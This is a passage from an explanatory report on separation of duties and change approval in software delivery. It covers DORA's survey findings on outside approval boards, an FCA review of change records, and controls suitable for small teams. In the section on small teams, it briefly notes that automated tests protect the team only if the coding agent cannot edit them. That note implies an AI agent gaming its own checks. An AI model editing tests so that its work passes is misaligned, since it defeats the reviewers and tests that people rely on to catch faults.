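Finally, separation can lead people to work around the controls, which is hard to measure because they hide it. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. Dana might run an agent on her own laptop, split a change into harmless-looking pieces or call it an emergency. The share of changes classed as emergencies is therefore worth tracking. It was 3 to 5% across the firms the FCA studied, but almost 20% at some firms. The higher share could mean that staff were avoiding the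 normal process, although the FCA also found a link with older technology. OpenAI recommends telling people which control blocked them and what evidence would justify an exception, so that they have less reason to look for a way round it.

### What DORA found about outside approval

The best-known evidence on the drawbacks of requiring approval comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a Google Cloud research programme unrelated to the EU regulation with the same initials. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) grouped survey respondents by how often they released software, how long changes took to reach production, how quickly they restored service after a failure and how often their changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes.

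DORA found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes. The data did support a possible reason why it might be associated with more, which is that extra approvals slow teams down, leading them to release changes in larger, riskier batches. An earlier book from the programme, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *External approval ineffectiveness*, had also linked outside approval to slower delivery and found no correlation with failure rates.

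These results show an association, and the survey can't establish its cause. DORA questioned people once, about their own organisations, and recruited them through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) describes data collected from over 31,000 professionals over six years, but the 2.6 figure comes from questions new to the 2019 survey, so it rests on that year's responses alone. The link between approvals and performance was also statistically weaker than most others in DORA's model (p < 0.05, where most had p < 0.001). A poor release record could also be the reason an organisation has an approval board, rather than the result of having one, since DORA itself observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals.

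The FCA's review is a useful comparison because it used firms' records of changes. Major changes, which boards commonly reviewed, caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Major changes are more complex, so the difference doesn't show that the boards did harm. Firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had fewer problems, which fits DORA's explanation. But firms with longer-established governance arrangements also did better, so the review doesn't support abolishing oversight.

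DORA's more recent work concerns AI more than approval boards. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and over 100 hours of qualitative data. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that AI adoption now correlates with higher throughput in DORA's data, but quotes the finding that it is also "associated with increasing instability". *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (DORA, 2026) is a guide to estimating financial returns and contains no new measurement of outside approval. It predicts that developers will spend more time checking generated code at first, and that testing and change approval will have to handle a larger volume to keep code from piling up before manual security reviews.

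None of this counts much against having a second person approve a change. DORA agrees that nobody should control a change from beginning to end, and its *Streamlining change approval* recommends meeting that goal through peer review, with automated tests to catch bad changes early. A colleague who knows the code can review a change the same day, while a board that usually knows less about it may not meet until the following week. However, the 2019 chapter on approvals gives no separate figure for peer review, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence against boards.

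Peer review can also become the bottleneck. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, DORA's lead, Harvey (2026), counts code reviews among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to move beyond. The 2019 advice dates from when people wrote nearly all the code and their colleagues could keep up with it.

The payments firm's arrangement is closer to peer review than to a board. Omar belongs to another team, which the EU rules for financial firms favour, but he reads the code and can approve a change within minutes. Lee and Ruth don't have to approve anything, so a change waits for them only if they object. If the firm required both of them to approve every release, it would create the kind of outside approval that DORA warns about. To check whether it is moving toward that, the firm can record how long changes wait for each approver, as DORA recommends, and what share of changes in each risk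 class needs manual approval.

### What a small team can do

A startup with three engineers can't fill the payments firm's eight human roles. It should give up the least valuable separations first and replace them with other controls.

| Engineers | Duties still kept apart | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Propose, approve and deploy, on sensitive changes | A second person for routine changes |
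| Two | Propose and approve, on sensitive changes | A separate person to deploy |
| One | None | All separation inside the team |

Sensitive changes here are those that delete data, move money, or alter access or the gates. On a team of two, the engineer who wrote a sensitive change can release it after the other approves it, provided the release service installs only the exact revision that was approved. The author then controls only the timing of the release. This weakens the separation less than letting authors approve their own work, because a second person still checks the change for mistakes. The team should first check that no contract or regulation requires stricter separation.

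Stronger automated tests can replace some of the missing reviewer's work. InfoQ (2026) reports that DORA's guide to the returns on AI recommends investing in automated testing and working in small batches. The tests protect a small team only if the coding agent can't edit them. An outside lawyer could supply the correct retention periods in an hour, and the tests would then check every later change against them.

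A staged release limits the damage from faults that the tests miss. For most changes, the team can release to 1% of customers, wait an hour and continue only if errors stay low. That doesn't work for a job that deletes records, because the first 1% of customers would already have lost theirs. Instead, the job can list the records on the first night without touching them. If the list looks right, the job hides those records for 30 days and then erases them. If the payments firm had done this, Ruth could have recovered the merchant's records in the morning without a backup. The team would keep personal data for another month, so it has to count those 30 days as part of the retention period.

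The remaining control is a monthly review after release by an outside engineer, who searches all the changes for self-approvals and reads the sensitive ones. Reading twenty sensitive changes at 15 minutes each would take five hours. The review can catch a mistake while it is still reversible, though it comes too late to prevent one. If the job erases hidden records after 30 days, the review should happen at least every three weeks instead of monthly, which leaves the team more than a week to restore anything the job should have kept.
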